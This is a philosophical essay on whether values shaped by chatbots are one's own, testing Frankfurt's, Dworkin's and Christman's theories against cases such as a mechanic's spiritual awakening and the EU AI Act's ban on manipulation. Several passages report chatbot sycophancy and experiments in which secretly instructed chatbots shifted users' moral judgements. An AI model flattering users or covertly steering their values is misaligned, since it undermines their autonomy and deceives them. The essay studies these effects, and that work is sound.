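# Procedural and Historical Theories of Autonomy Applied to Values Shaped by AI

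## What it means for a value shaped by AI to be one's own

Personal autonomy means governing one's life by motives and values that are in some sense one's own. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about what "one's own" requires, often using imaginary cases about hypnotists, brainwashers and drug addicts. Chatbots have added real cases. Hundreds of millions of people now use one every week, some to talk about how they should live, and experiments have begun to show that such conversations can change what people value.

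CNN (2025) interviewed one such person, Travis Tanner, a 43-year-old auto mechanic from Idaho who had started using ChatGPT less than a year earlier for help at work and to communicate with Spanish-speaking colleagues. One night in late April he brought up religion, which had never meant much to him. He came away believing in God and in his own mission to "awaken others". The chatbot's replies called him a "spark bearer", and he now calls the chatbot Lumina. Tanner stands by these beliefs. He describes himself as calmer and as a more patient father, and when the interviewer asked whether his life had completely changed, he agreed, according to East Idaho News' *Idaho man says ChatGPT sparked a 'spiritual awakening'*. Kay, his wife of 14 years, fears for his grip on reality and for their marriage. The April conversation coincided with an update that OpenAI withdrew within days because it had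 made the model "sycophantic", or too eager to please and validate the user.

Tanner endorses his mission and can explain what it has done for him. But he might never have had it if he had raised the subject a month earlier, with a different version of the software. Theories of autonomy differ over how much each of these facts matters in deciding whether the mission is his own.

### The basic distinctions

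Kant used "autonomy" for the capacity to give oneself the moral law. Personal autonomy is broader, since a person can have or lack it in any part of life. It also differs from freedom, which is the ability to act on one's desires, because it concerns whether those desires are one's own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) divides the usual requirements for autonomy into two kinds. Competency conditions specify the abilities an autonomous person needs, such as reasoning, self-control and reflection, and authenticity conditions specify when a motive or value counts as the person's own. Kay Tanner's fear about her husband's grip on reality is a worry about competency, and he answers it when he insists that he is not suffering from a psychosis. Even if he is right, the authenticity of his values remains in doubt, because a clear-headed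 man with good self-control can still hold a value that someone or something else put there.

Writers on the ethics of AI draw a related distinction between risks to authenticity and risks to agency. AI threatens authenticity when it interferes with how people form their beliefs and desires. A recommendation system might, for example, narrow what a woman sees until her tastes fit what it offers. AI threatens agency when it removes the freedom or opportunities people need to act on their desires, as when a government uses facial recognition to watch its opponents. The two risks also need different remedies, since a ban on facial recognition in public places does nothing for someone whose tastes a legal app has distorted. Nothing in Tanner's story limits what he can do, and whether an AI-shaped value is one's own is a question about authenticity rather than agency.

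Autonomy can also mean either a basic status or an ideal. Basic autonomy is the status of an independent person who can speak for herself and answer for what she does. Ideal autonomy is a life as free as possible of manipulation and self-distortion, which perhaps nobody achieves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, any plausible account of basic autonomy must imply that most adults have it, unless they suffer from a debilitating pathology or live under oppression. The reason is that legal responsibility, equal political standing and protection from other people's paternalism all depend on basic autonomy, so a theory that denied it to half the population would put those in doubt too.

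A person can be autonomous overall but not in one respect. The standard example is a smoker who runs her own life but cannot control her smoking. We can therefore ask whether Tanner's mission is his own without deciding whether he is autonomous in general. The same goes for other AI-shaped values, meaning values whose content or strength is partly explained by the person's interaction with AI systems.

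Much of the research on AI persuasion measures opinions rather than values. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) follow the psychologist Shalom Schwartz in treating values as goals that hold across situations and that a person ranks by importance. Caring more about security than about adventure affects a person's choice of job, partner and holiday, while an opinion about a new bypass concerns only that bypass. Rahman and colleagues also distinguish a person's settled ranking of values, which usually changes over years, from the priorities active during a particular decision, which can shift within minutes.

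### Procedure, substance and history

Most modern accounts of personal autonomy are procedural, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*. On these accounts, autonomy depends on whether a person has endorsed a value through the right sort of reflection, whatever the value is, so a nun under a vow of obedience can be as autonomous as a hedonist. Substantive accounts rule out some values or conditions of life even if the person endorses them. Their defenders deny that someone who chooses to live at another person's command is self-governed, even if that person chose while thinking clearly and under no pressure. Proceduralists reply that this reserves the term for lives the theorist approves of. The two sides would disagree in the same way about a man who resolved to let a chatbot settle every serious choice he faced.

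Proceduralists disagree about whether a person's past matters to autonomy. Some use a structural test, which depends only on how the person's attitudes fit together now, while others use a historical test, which also depends on how those attitudes came about. Two women could have identical beliefs, desires and feelings about those desires, even though one arrived at hers over twenty years of argument and experience and a hypnotist installed the other's last night. They must get the same result on a structural test but can get different results on a historical one. The structural approach still draws on the intuition that people fail to govern themselves when something moves them against their own will, and whether that is happening is a fact about the present.

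Three American philosophers developed the theories that bear most directly on values shaped by AI. Harry Frankfurt proposes a structural test, under which a desire is a person's own when she wants it to be the one that moves her to act. He calls this want a second-order volition. Gerald Dworkin adds a requirement of procedural independence, which means that her identification with the desire must not result from influences that subvert her reflection. John Christman requires non-alienation, meaning that if she reflected without distortion on the value and its history, she would not feel constrained by the value and want to repudiate it.

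Each theory depends on different facts about Tanner. Frankfurt would need to know only what Tanner now wants to be moved by. Dworkin would want to know how the replies affected Tanner's thinking that night in April, for instance whether they answered his doubts with reasons or overcame them with flattery. For Christman, much would depend on how Tanner would feel about his mission after reading OpenAI's account of what had gone wrong with the update.

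### Why outside influence settles nothing

Tanner's critics may be tempted to skip the theory and argue that the mission is not his because it came from outside him.

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) points out, everything a person does responds to circumstances she never controlled. Other people taught her the language in which she reflects on her values, and probably the habit of reflecting too. If an outside origin were enough to disqualify a value, neither the honesty she learned from her parents nor the conviction a friend argued her into last week would be her own. Nobody would have any values of their own, and the minimum that basic autonomy has to respect would be gone. John Stuart Mill prized individuality and saw no conflict between it and outside influence. For Mill, a person of character has desires that express his own nature "as it has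 been developed and modified by his own culture."

This applies to machines as well as parents. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) holds that many outside influences change a person's view while preserving her autonomy, and it uses philosophical discussion as the model. It also warns that digital rhetoric tends to undermine people's ownership of their views. These claims are compatible because they concern different ways of changing someone's mind.

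Incompatibilists hold that a person does not govern a motive if events beyond her control fully determine it, and that brainwashing merely makes this condition easier to see. They may be right about the metaphysics. But if all motives are determined this way, their view does not distinguish a mother's advice from a rigged chatbot's influence, so it does not help us judge Tanner's case. A useful account must separate influences that undermine autonomy from those that merely help make a person who she is.

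### Continuous, invisible and pervasive shaping

AI influence is hardest for these theories to handle when it is at once continuous, invisible and pervasive. It is continuous when it comes in many small steps, the way someone who moves to another part of the country picks up the local accent over many conversations. It is invisible when the person does not notice it, as when a remark she has forgotten still affects her view of a neighbour. It is pervasive when it reaches most areas of a life or most of a population, as a national curriculum reaches nearly every child.

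These features often occur separately. The curriculum is public. Tanner can date his change to a single night, so his case, though dramatic, lacks the gradual and unnoticed character that makes other cases hard. The case of a 65-year-old electrician in Alberta comes closer to the continuous kind. In *A Chatbot Saved My Life*, an essay in Maclean's, he describes spending more than 520 hours with ChatGPT since 2024, during and after a divorce and a severe depression. The conversations extended to his moods, diet and cooking, and he reports becoming more patient with himself and others. But he was watching the change as it happened, and had the chatbot write reports charting his progress.

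Brief influence can also go unnoticed. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performed badly. They then discussed half of the acts with a chatbot that had secret instructions to shift their ratings, and the other half with a neutral one. Among the 26 people whom the chatbot pushed in both directions, ratings fell from 7.49 to 7.10 where it argued for leniency and rose from 3.19 to 4.44 where it argued for strictness. Two weeks later, the ratings were 6.97 and 4.67. Ratings of the acts discussed with the neutral chatbot stayed about the same.

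Two things complicate the result. The chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway when people answer a second time, although Teng and colleagues report further analyses that rule out this explanation. Their evidence that nobody noticed the push is also indirect. Participants found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing, but people can notice a push and still like the chatbot behind it.

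A chatbot instructed not to advocate any value can still shift people's priorities, at least for a few minutes. Rahman and colleagues had 200 American adults write advice for people facing real dilemmas. Some first spent up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had been instructed not to recommend an action or advocate any value. The rest read a fixed text of AI-generated considerations. Compared with those who read the text, those who talked to a chatbot shifted towards personal priorities such as achievement, and away from social ones, by 0.31 to 0.43 scale points, a small to medium effect. The difference had almost disappeared by the next task, which everyone did without a chatbot. An experiment with one conversation cannot show whether such shifts would accumulate with daily use or fade each time.

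The evidence that AI use is widespread is better than the evidence about its effects. Teng and colleagues cite an estimate of 900 million weekly ChatGPT users. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) classified about 639,000 conversations with Claude, each from a different user. Roughly 6% of them sought guidance on what to do in the user's own life, most often about health, work, relationships or money. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) found in public usage data that the use of chatbots as authorities on subjective personal questions grew between 2023 and 2026.

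### What a usable verdict requires

A theory can be right about what autonomy is and still not help a user, a parent or a regulator judge a particular case. A usable verdict meets four requirements.

The test is determinate, meaning that it gives an answer once the facts of a case are given. Two careful people who apply it do not reach opposite answers merely because they interpret a key term differently.

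It rests on evidence that someone could obtain, but such evidence is hard to get. Anthropic concedes that its transcripts cannot show whether Claude changed anyone's mind. The electrician also had counselling and antidepressants, so even he can only estimate how much of his new patience came from the chatbot. Experiments with control groups are better at identifying causes, but they mostly measure average effects. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, what participants thought of the chatbot did not predict whose priorities had changed.

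It distinguishes between kinds of influence. A single verdict on all chatbots would be too coarse, since the same product can reason with a user in one conversation and flatter her in the next. Using an automated grader, Anthropic found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of guidance conversations overall and in 38% of those about spirituality, the subject Tanner had raised with a rival company's model.

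A test of whether a value shaped by AI is one's own should not condemn ordinary upbringing. Parents shape a child continuously, mostly without her noticing, and in nearly every area of her life. A test that rejected AI-shaped values for those features alone would also have to reject most of what decent people believe. A test that approved of everything would avoid that result, but it would not distinguish a patient teacher's influence from a flatterer's.

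## Frankfurt's test and the willing addict

Frankfurt's test cannot condemn ordinary upbringing, because it takes no account of a person's past. He devised it in his 1971 paper *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* to explain what distinguishes persons from other creatures and what it takes for a person's will to be free, not as a theory of autonomy. Watson (1982) reprinted the paper in *Free Will* beside a criticism of his own. Writers on autonomy adopted Frankfurt's account as a model of self-government, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*. In a later essay, quoted by Peeters (2016) in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, Frankfurt himself contrasts acting on impulse with "the autonomy of being under his own control". Still, an account that works for free will or moral responsibility may not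 work for autonomy, and the difference matters when someone else has produced a person's attitudes.

### Three addicts

A first-order desire is a desire to do or not do something, such as a desire to smoke. People have many of these at once, and Frankfurt uses "will" for whichever one moves a person to act. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or to be without, some first-order desire. A second-order volition is a second-order desire that a particular first-order desire be one's will.

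Frankfurt explains the difference with a physician who treats drug addicts and thinks he could help them more if he knew what craving was like, so he wants to desire the drug. He does not want that desire to move him to act, and he might sensibly make sure he could not act on it. He therefore has a second-order desire without a second-order volition. By contrast, a man who wants his desire to concentrate on his work to move him to act has a second-order volition. He must also already have the desire to concentrate, since nobody can want to be moved by a desire he does not have.

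On Frankfurt's view, second-order volitions make someone a person. He calls a creature without them a wanton. Animals and very young children are wantons, and some adults may be too. A wanton can be clever and plan carefully how to get what he wants, but he does not care which of his desires moves him.

Frankfurt then describes addicts with the same physiological condition and the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict hates his addiction. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and his second-order volition is to act on the desire to refrain. When he takes the drug anyway, he can say that a force other than his own moved him, even though the craving is literally his.

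The wanton addict may have the same two conflicting desires, but he has no second-order volition about them, so he neither wins nor loses when one of them prevails. Frankfurt does not call him neutral, because that would suggest he had considered both desires and found them equally acceptable.

The willing addict is delighted with his addiction. If his craving began to fade, he would do what he could to revive it. Frankfurt says that this man's will is not free, since the craving would move him whether he liked it or not. But he takes the drug "freely and of his own free will", because he also wants the craving to move him, and by wanting this he has made it his own. He may therefore be morally responsible for taking the drug. Sripada (2017) observes in *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts* that neither addict controls what he does, but they differ in whether the action expresses the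 self.

Rostbøll (2004), in *Freedom as Satisfaction?*, separates two standards in that verdict. The willing addict fails the demanding standard, which requires that he could have made a different desire his will, but passes the weaker one, which requires only that he have the will he wants. Rostbøll argues that Frankfurt later dropped the demanding standard, and the lectures Frankfurt (2005) published as *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right* support this. Frankfurt says there that someone who acts from a desire he wholeheartedly wants to act from has as much freedom as we can conceive of. The change is important for values shaped by AI because the demanding standard would make us ask whether a user could have resisted a chatbot's persuasion, while the weaker one requires only that she now have the motives she wants.

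### What makes the endorsement one's own?

If the willing addict's craving is his own because he wants it to move him, what makes that further want his own? Watson raised this objection in 1975. He argued that second-order desires are still only desires, and that a person could be a wanton about them, having them without caring which prevailed. Bringing them into a conflict adds more competing desires but gives none of them special authority. If a second-order desire is his own only because he has a third-order desire in favor of it, then the third-order desire needs a fourth, and so on without end.

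Taylor (2010), in *Moral Responsibility and Subverting Causes*, illustrates the problem with two addicts, William and Wanda. Both want their craving to determine what they do. But Wanda wants this only because of her addiction, and she has no view about wanting it. Her endorsement looks as wanton as the craving, yet Frankfurt's 1971 definitions do not distinguish it from William's.

A second-order desire can even be more foreign to a person than the first-order desire it opposes. One exercise for students at Pomona College is to think of someone who would be freer acting on her first-order desires than on her second-order ones. An example might be a woman with the kind of puritan upbringing Watson describes, who wishes out of habit that she had no sexual desires but on reflection sees nothing wrong with them.

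Frankfurt anticipated the regress. In the 1971 paper he says that nothing stops people from forming desires of ever higher orders except "common sense and, perhaps, a saving fatigue". But he also says that when a person identifies decisively with a first-order desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, so that no question about them remains. Watson replied that this amounts to an arbitrary refusal to go any further. He was right about the answer as Frankfurt gave it, because the fact that people stop asking does not explain why the desire they stop at should represent them. Frankfurt conceded, as Peeters records, that his account had been "terribly obscure", but he denied that the stopping point was arbitrary.

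His next answer, in the 1987 essay *Identification and Wholeheartedness*, uses an analogy with arithmetic. Someone adds up a column of figures, checks the total and gets the same result. She could go on checking for ever, but if she expects further checks to agree, she has a reason to stop. In the same way, Frankfurt says, a commitment is decisive when a person makes it believing that no further accurate inquiry would require her to change her mind. She is wholehearted when no conflict remains among her higher-order attitudes.

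This explains why stopping need not be arbitrary, but it is less clear why deciding should make a desire one's own. Taylor points out that people have desires about which decisions to make, so we can also ask whether a decision is one's own. Rostbøll, following the philosopher Michael Bratman, adds that people make decisions they do not identify with. The analogy also has a weakness. If the woman does every check on the same faulty calculator, she will get the same wrong total each time. Frankfurt requires her to believe that accurate inquiry would confirm her answer, but that belief can be false. Similarly, agreement among a person's attitudes is poor evidence that they are sound if one influence has distorted them all in the same way.

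Frankfurt gave his third answer in *The Faintest Passion* in 1992. The person must now be satisfied with her endorsing desire, and he describes satisfaction as "simply having no interest in making changes" to one's state of mind. Satisfaction involves no further desire, judgement or decision, so nothing at a higher level needs endorsing. Peeters and Rostbøll both concede that this stops the regress.

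Frankfurt's appeal to satisfaction makes being oneself look rather passive. Rostbøll thinks the satisfied person is hard to tell from the wanton, who also has no interest in making changes. Frankfurt has a partial defence, because the satisfied person still endorses a first-order desire and is at peace with endorsing it, whereas the wanton endorses nothing. But Killmister, in *The Woody Allen Puzzle*, reports a worry shared by Bratman and David Velleman that depression or ennui could leave a person with the second-order volition Frankfurt requires. Someone who no longer has the energy to mind what moves him is hardly governing himself. Rostbøll concludes that we also need to know how a person came to be satisfied, which Frankfurt's account leaves out.

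### Accepting a trait and approving of it

"Identification" can mean acknowledging a trait as part of oneself or thinking well of it. The willing addict does both, so his case does not show which of them matters.

Frankfurt's later texts favour acknowledgement. In the lectures, he says that people consent to their motives "with a welcoming approval, or in weary resignation", and that either kind of consent makes the motives authentic expressions of themselves. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare cite his reply to Watson for the same point, that a person can identify with a desire without approving of it. In 1971, he had already written that a second-order volition need not express a moral view and that a person may form one capriciously, without serious thought about what is at stake.

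Killmister's example of Sally shows why the difference between the two meanings matters. Sally is afraid of flying and knows the fear is irrational, since she happily drives every day and driving is more dangerous. But she regards the fear as an important part of who she is and would feel untrue to herself if she ignored it when planning a holiday. The fear is her own if identification means acknowledgement, but not if it means approval. Killmister therefore recognises two kinds of endorsement, judging an attitude to be reasonable and treating it as a reason to act, and lets each contribute to autonomy separately. Sally then scores low on the first and high on the second, which seems to describe her better than a single yes or no.

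Cases like hers will be common among people whose values AI has shaped. Suppose a man notices that months of talking to a chatbot about his career have made him care much more about money. He does not admire this in himself, but he shrugs and says that it is what he is like now. Two careful people could apply Frankfurt's test to him and reach opposite verdicts, depending on whether they think it requires him to welcome the influence or only to stop resisting it. Frankfurt's later reading, which requires only the second, would settle the matter but make the test very easy to pass.

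Disowning a motive raises a similar difficulty. Velleman, whose argument Peeters takes up, compares Frankfurt's idea with the case of Freud's patient the Rat Man, who both loved and hated his father. In Velleman's view, the patient became ill because he acknowledged the love but treated the hatred as foreign. People who declare that a motive is no part of them may be describing the person they would like to be. Frankfurt replied that repression hides a desire from consciousness, whereas dissociating oneself from a desire does not. But he says in his own lectures that people put up "barriers of repression and inhibition" against desires they find unacceptable, perhaps without being aware of it, which weakens his reply. So a user's insistence that a new habit of mind is the chatbot's doing and nothing to do with him does not settle whether the habit is his own.

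### When someone else installs the endorsement

Stump (1988), in *Sanctification, Hardening of the Heart, and Frankfurt's Concept of Free Will*, describes a man whose brain contains a device that scientists use to make him want to stay in a room. He does not will this freely. If the device also gives him a second-order volition, so that he wants his desire to stay to be what moves him, and he feels no urge to change any of this, he meets Frankfurt's conditions. Yet he seems as much a puppet as before, and Stump lists this objection among the most common criticisms of Frankfurt.

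Watson raises a similar question about the citizens of *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a society that conditions people from before birth to like the lives it assigns them. Their second-order volitions might all be effective. Watson concludes that brainwashing and indoctrination need a different treatment from compulsion, and he concedes that his own theory handles these cases no better. On that theory, people act unfreely when their desires move them against their values, which are the principles and ends they would defend in a cool moment as making up a good life. A thorough indoctrinator would shape those values too, so the person's desires and values would agree.

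Frankfurt does not regard such cases as counterexamples. In 1971 he wrote that someone else can coherently be responsible for a person's having free will. In a footnote, he considers a willing addict whom another person deliberately addicted to the drug. He says both may be fully responsible for the addict's taking it, and compares them to two people who simultaneously flick separate switches for the same light, neither aware of the other. Each is fully, but not solely, responsible for the light going on.

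In the lectures, Frankfurt argues more generally that a person becomes responsible for his character by taking responsibility for it, whether or not he helped to produce it. What counts is "our current effort to define and to manage ourselves". He rejects Aristotle's view that people are responsible for their characters because they helped to cause them. Even if causes outside a person's control, or blind chance, brought his desires and volitions into harmony, Frankfurt says, his will would be free.

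This is a serious argument. If an outside origin does not disqualify the values that parents and accidents produce, we need a reason to think it is worse when someone instills values deliberately. A manipulator wrongs his victim, but that is a fact about his conduct and does not settle whether the victim is at odds with herself.

The comparison with the light switches supports Frankfurt only in part, because it depends on the two people acting independently. In the footnote, too, the other person has caused only the addiction, and nothing suggests that he also caused the addict's delight in it. Someone who causes both has in effect moved the other person's finger on the switch. We might still hold the addict answerable for what he does, as Frankfurt wants, since he acts willingly and would do it again. But it is odd to say that a man governs himself if someone else's plan explains both what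 he wants and his contentment with wanting it. Frankfurt's reply is therefore stronger as a claim about responsibility than as a claim about autonomy. Dworkin tries to fill this gap with his condition of procedural independence.

The difficulty can arise without brain devices or a manipulator. Taylor describes Samantha, who is on her way to give a talk about the Good Samaritan and walks past a man slumped in a doorway. She would have stopped if someone had not just told her that she was running late. If she learned that this remark had made the difference, she would be shocked and would not identify with what she had done. She meets Frankfurt's condition only because she does not know why she acted. Taylor calls causes like this remark subverting and uses psychological research to argue that they are common.

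Frankfurt could answer that what Samantha would think if she were better informed is irrelevant, because his theory concerns people as they are, with the knowledge they have. This answer is consistent, but it means that a motive can escape challenge because the person doesn't know what influenced it.

### What follows for values shaped by AI

With Frankfurt's later additions, the test amounts to a rule about a single moment:

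*A value is a person's own at a given moment if, at that moment, she wants it to move her to act and is satisfied with wanting this, meaning that she has no inclination to change it.*

Frankfurt wrote mainly about desires, but values last longer than most desires. His lectures connect the two through caring. To care about something is to want to go on wanting it, and to be ready to revive the desire if it fades. The willing addict cares about his craving in this sense. Caring concerns what a person will want in the future, but it is a fact about her present state, so Frankfurt's test can cover values without considering her past.

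If Travis Tanner is as settled in his mission as he says, on this rule the mission is his own, just as it would be if he had reached it through years of prayer and study. OpenAI's withdrawal of the version of ChatGPT he was using does not count against the mission being his own. Alfred Mele's cases of psychological twins, which belong with Christman's test, raise the question of whether this result is acceptable.

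Frankfurt's test also does not depend on whether a person noticed the influence. He says that identifying with what is in one's mind is mostly "the default condition", so effortless that people generally do not notice it. Someone who acquires a value without noticing will therefore usually accept it without noticing too. In the experiment by Teng and colleagues, a participant's moral judgements could still be different two weeks after a chatbot with secret instructions had argued with her. We cannot tell from the ratings alone whether she wanted those judgements to guide her. If she did, and felt no urge to revise them, they were her own by Frankfurt's test, regardless of the secret instructions.

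A deeper influence can do better on Frankfurt's test than a shallow one. Suppose a shopping assistant gives a woman a taste for expensive clothes. If she disapproves of the taste and wishes it did not steer her, the taste fails the test, as the unwilling addict's craving does. If the assistant also persuades her that she is the sort of person who deserves such clothes, and she is comfortable with that opinion, the taste passes. By interfering with more of her mind, the assistant has removed her disapproval, which was the only evidence the test could use against the taste.

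Continuous shaping has a similar effect. A woman who cares about privacy would try to revive that concern if she noticed it fading. But if a year of convenient suggestions weakens both the concern and her wish to keep it at about the same pace, she may never feel a conflict. She then passes Frankfurt's test in January, believing that privacy matters, and again in December, believing that it doesn't, even if the December view would have appalled her in January.

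These results count heavily against the rule as a protection from manipulation, but it has real strengths. Frankfurt's test identifies one common way technology can undermine people's autonomy. Someone who opens a chatbot every night while wishing that he did not want to is in the position of the unwilling addict. The test also does not require knowing how the habit began. A user may have deleted her conversations or forgotten most of them, but an interviewer can still ask which values she wants to act on and whether any part of her would like to change them. Her answers are fallible, since Frankfurt warns that people deceive themselves about second-order desires as easily as about first-order ones, but they are easier to obtain than a record of her past.

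Frankfurt's test also respects what people say they stand by. Converts, people whose friends argued them out of eating meat, and users who defend their attachment to an AI companion all have reason to resent being told that their values are not their own. On Frankfurt's view, an outsider who says so must find a conflict within the person, and disapproving of the source is not enough. Pointing to the faulty update would not show that the mission is foreign to Kay Tanner's husband, because she would also have to find in him some desire to be rid of the mission.

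## Dworkin's test and the rules against manipulative AI

Under Dworkin's test, Kay Tanner could make a different argument. She could accept that her husband approves of his mission without reservation, but ask what happened to his thinking on the night he began to approve of it.

### Authenticity plus procedural independence

In *The Concept of Autonomy*, Dworkin (1981) set two conditions for autonomy. Authenticity, which resembles Frankfurt's test, requires that a person identify with his desires, goals and values. Procedural independence requires that nothing has influenced him in ways that make this identification "in some way alien to the individual". Suppose a hypnotist makes a man want to join the army and also makes him glad that he wants to. The wish is his in the sense that it is in his mind and will lead him to enlist, but in Dworkin's terms it is not his *own*, because the hypnotist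 also caused him to identify with it.

Dworkin's condition allows a person's values to have outside causes. In a 1976 paper on behaviour control, he wrote that people cannot adopt their motivations from scratch but can judge them afterwards. Vice (1999), in *Personal Autonomy: Philosophy and Literature*, therefore reads the condition as excluding only certain influences. On her reading, a value that was acquired badly can still meet the condition later. For example, a woman whose parents beat their religion into her can examine it at thirty and decide to keep it, as long as the beatings have not left her unable to examine it.

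Dworkin also does not object when a person gives up control. He uses the example of Odysseus, who orders his sailors to tie him to the mast and ignore whatever he says when he hears the Sirens. Dawson (2024) explains in *A Critical Examination of the Concept of Autonomy in Law* that the story separates autonomy from liberty, because the sailors help Odysseus live as he wants to by restricting his liberty. A man who tells a chatbot to nag him about his drinking, and to keep nagging when he objects, is doing much the same, because he chose the pressure that the nagging puts on him.

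Dworkin's examples of influences that subvert reflection are hypnotic suggestion, manipulation, coercive persuasion and subliminal influence. These differ more than they seem to. Nobody notices a subliminal message, but a prisoner whose captors deprive him of sleep and company until he adopts their politics knows what they are doing. "Manipulation" is hardly an example, since it is more or less what we are trying to define. Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, points out that hypnosis and subliminal messages both force a person to prefer something, rather than stopping her from doing what she prefers. We can therefore look for subversion in how preferences are formed, but we still need a way to recognise it, because a mother who talks her son out of smoking also changes what he prefers, and we would need to know why her talking does not count as force.

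Christman (1988), in *Constructing the Inner Citadel*, describes a much-discussed case of a woman whose upbringing has led her to see life as a subservient housewife as her true calling. She approves of her desire to serve, so she passes Frankfurt's test. Vice thinks that such a woman lacks procedural independence if nobody ever made her aware that she could live differently. Vice may be right about her, but most children hear little about ways of life that their parents ignore. If a farmer's son has never considered becoming a dancer, his love of farming seems no less his own.

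### From endorsement to capacity

Dworkin changed his theory when he republished the article as a chapter of his 1988 book *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy*. Autonomy no longer required a person to identify with her desires, only to be able to reflect on them critically and to accept or change them in light of her higher-order preferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he was responding partly to objections about what identification means. Under the revised theory, Killmister's Sally, who accepts her fear of flying as part of herself but thinks it irrational, is no longer hard to classify. Her autonomy depends on whether she can ask herself if she should go along with the fear, and act on her answer.

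Vice reports two further reasons for the change. Dworkin came to think that brainwashers mainly damage a victim's ability to accept or reject desires, and that which desires the victim ends up accepting matters less. He also noticed that a person can approve of a desire in the morning and resent it by the evening. He did not want a person's autonomy to change with her moods, because he regarded autonomy as a feature of a whole life or a long part of one.

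The 1981 formula can test a single value, but the capacity version tests a person. Suppose a hypnotist gives a woman a taste for opera and leaves her mind otherwise unchanged. She can reflect on the taste and could drop it if it began to bore her, so she has the capacity Dworkin describes, but that doesn't show the taste is her own. The philosopher Alfred Mele, whom Vice cites, observes that autonomy now looks like a "wholly internal matter", since a person can have the capacity however she acquired it.

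Dworkin kept his remarks about subversion in the 1988 book, though, so he probably did not mean to drop procedural independence. On the most charitable reading, procedural independence now protects the capacity for reflection, so an influence subverts reflection when it leaves a person less able to step back from her desires and revise them.

Vice's own objection is that someone could have this capacity and never use it. Her example is Isabel Archer in Henry James's *The Portrait of a Lady*, who is intelligent and has every advantage but lives under another person's control. Isabel would count as autonomous on the 1988 definition, and Vice concludes that autonomy must be a condition that people achieve and can lose. Christman doubts that the required ability is clear. Dworkin accepts that certain disabilities are compatible with autonomy, which leaves it uncertain how much a person must be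 able to do.

### Where influence becomes subversion

Dworkin wrote that his theory had to separate influences that subvert people's critical faculties from those that "promote and improve them", and to do so "in a non ad hoc fashion", rather than by simply listing the influences we already dislike.

Other writers have found it just as hard to separate manipulation from acceptable influence. In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, Sunstein (2015) calls a statement manipulative if it does not "sufficiently engage or appeal to" people's capacity for reflective choice, so his definition depends on what counts as sufficient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* reports that most medical ethicists think manipulation undermines consent but agree far less about which influences are manipulative. They disagree most visibly about nudges, which are subtle prompts that steer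 a choice without coercion.

Dworkin's test also requires a standard of good reflection, because without one we can't say whether an influence improves reflection. A seminary and a law school both teach their students to reflect, but each might think the other's graduates reflect badly. If we answer that good reflection is the kind by which a person governs herself, we have used autonomy to explain one of its own conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a more general version of this problem, that independence may have no fixed meaning until we know which kinds of independence self-rule requires.

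We could avoid the circle by measuring reflection against objective reasons, so that an influence improves reflection if it brings people closer to what they have good reason to believe and value. But then a chatbot that used lurid stories to frighten a man out of a superstition might count as having improved his reflection. Christman objects that such a standard disconnects autonomy from the decisions and judgements of real people. A woman could meet it by having sensible values, even if she had no part in forming them.

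Dworkin responded by characterising autonomy instead of defining it, because he thought a set of necessary and sufficient conditions would remove the complexity that makes the concept useful. On this view, a theory can be adequate if it has clear cases at either end and an unsettled middle. His revision also improves on a list of subversive influences by explaining what makes them subversive. If subversion is damage to the capacity to step back and revise, we can explain why brainwashing is subversive and a course in logic is not, without first deciding which values are a person's own.

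In his 1991 paper, Christman writes that Dworkin's reply does not secure the theory against what he calls the incompleteness problem. His earlier survey helps explain why. If a person's endorsement of a desire does not need another endorsement above it, something else must make the endorsement autonomous, and a theory that leaves this out has no foundation. Christman imagines a hypnotist who also tells his victim to keep identifying with the implanted desire after learning of the hypnosis. The capacity version can handle this case, because the victim has lost the ability to revise the desire. It has more trouble with an influence that only makes one conclusion more likely and leaves the person free to reconsider. Christman's own remedy is to consider how the person would feel about the value if she knew its history.

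He also argues against any list of subversive processes. For any process we name, he says, he can imagine someone who autonomously wants to form her choices that way. Smokers, for example, pay hypnotists to make them dislike cigarettes. If we listed hypnosis, we would have to condemn this treatment unless we exempted influences that people have chosen, and then we would have to ask whether the choice was their own.

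I think Christman is right that the theory is incomplete.

 

Legislators and AI companies have still had to write rules, and those rules show how much a list can cover without the missing criterion.

### The European ban

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, turns two of Dworkin's examples into law. Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) has forbidden anyone to market or use an AI system that employs subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes someone significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

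The Act therefore protects behaviour, and protects decisions because behaviour depends on them. It covers values only indirectly. If a chatbot covertly taught its users to care less about privacy, the ban would not apply until someone could identify a harmful decision and show that the user would otherwise have decided differently. The Act also departs from Dworkin by requiring harm, since for him a benevolent hypnotist violates procedural independence just as a malicious one does.

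An effect on behaviour is enough for the ban to apply, and the preamble adds that nobody need have intended the harm. But the word "purposefully" suggests that accidental manipulation is allowed. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 narrow this gap by covering systems that learn manipulative techniques in training without their developers intending it. The Commission leaves lawful persuasion outside the ban, meaning influence that is open about its aims and helps people weigh relevant information. The preamble also exempts lawful medical treatment, such as psychological therapy with the patient's explicit consent. That exception would protect a properly run AI therapist that used suggestion on a consenting patient, so the legislators have answered Christman's objection for one kind of chosen influence.

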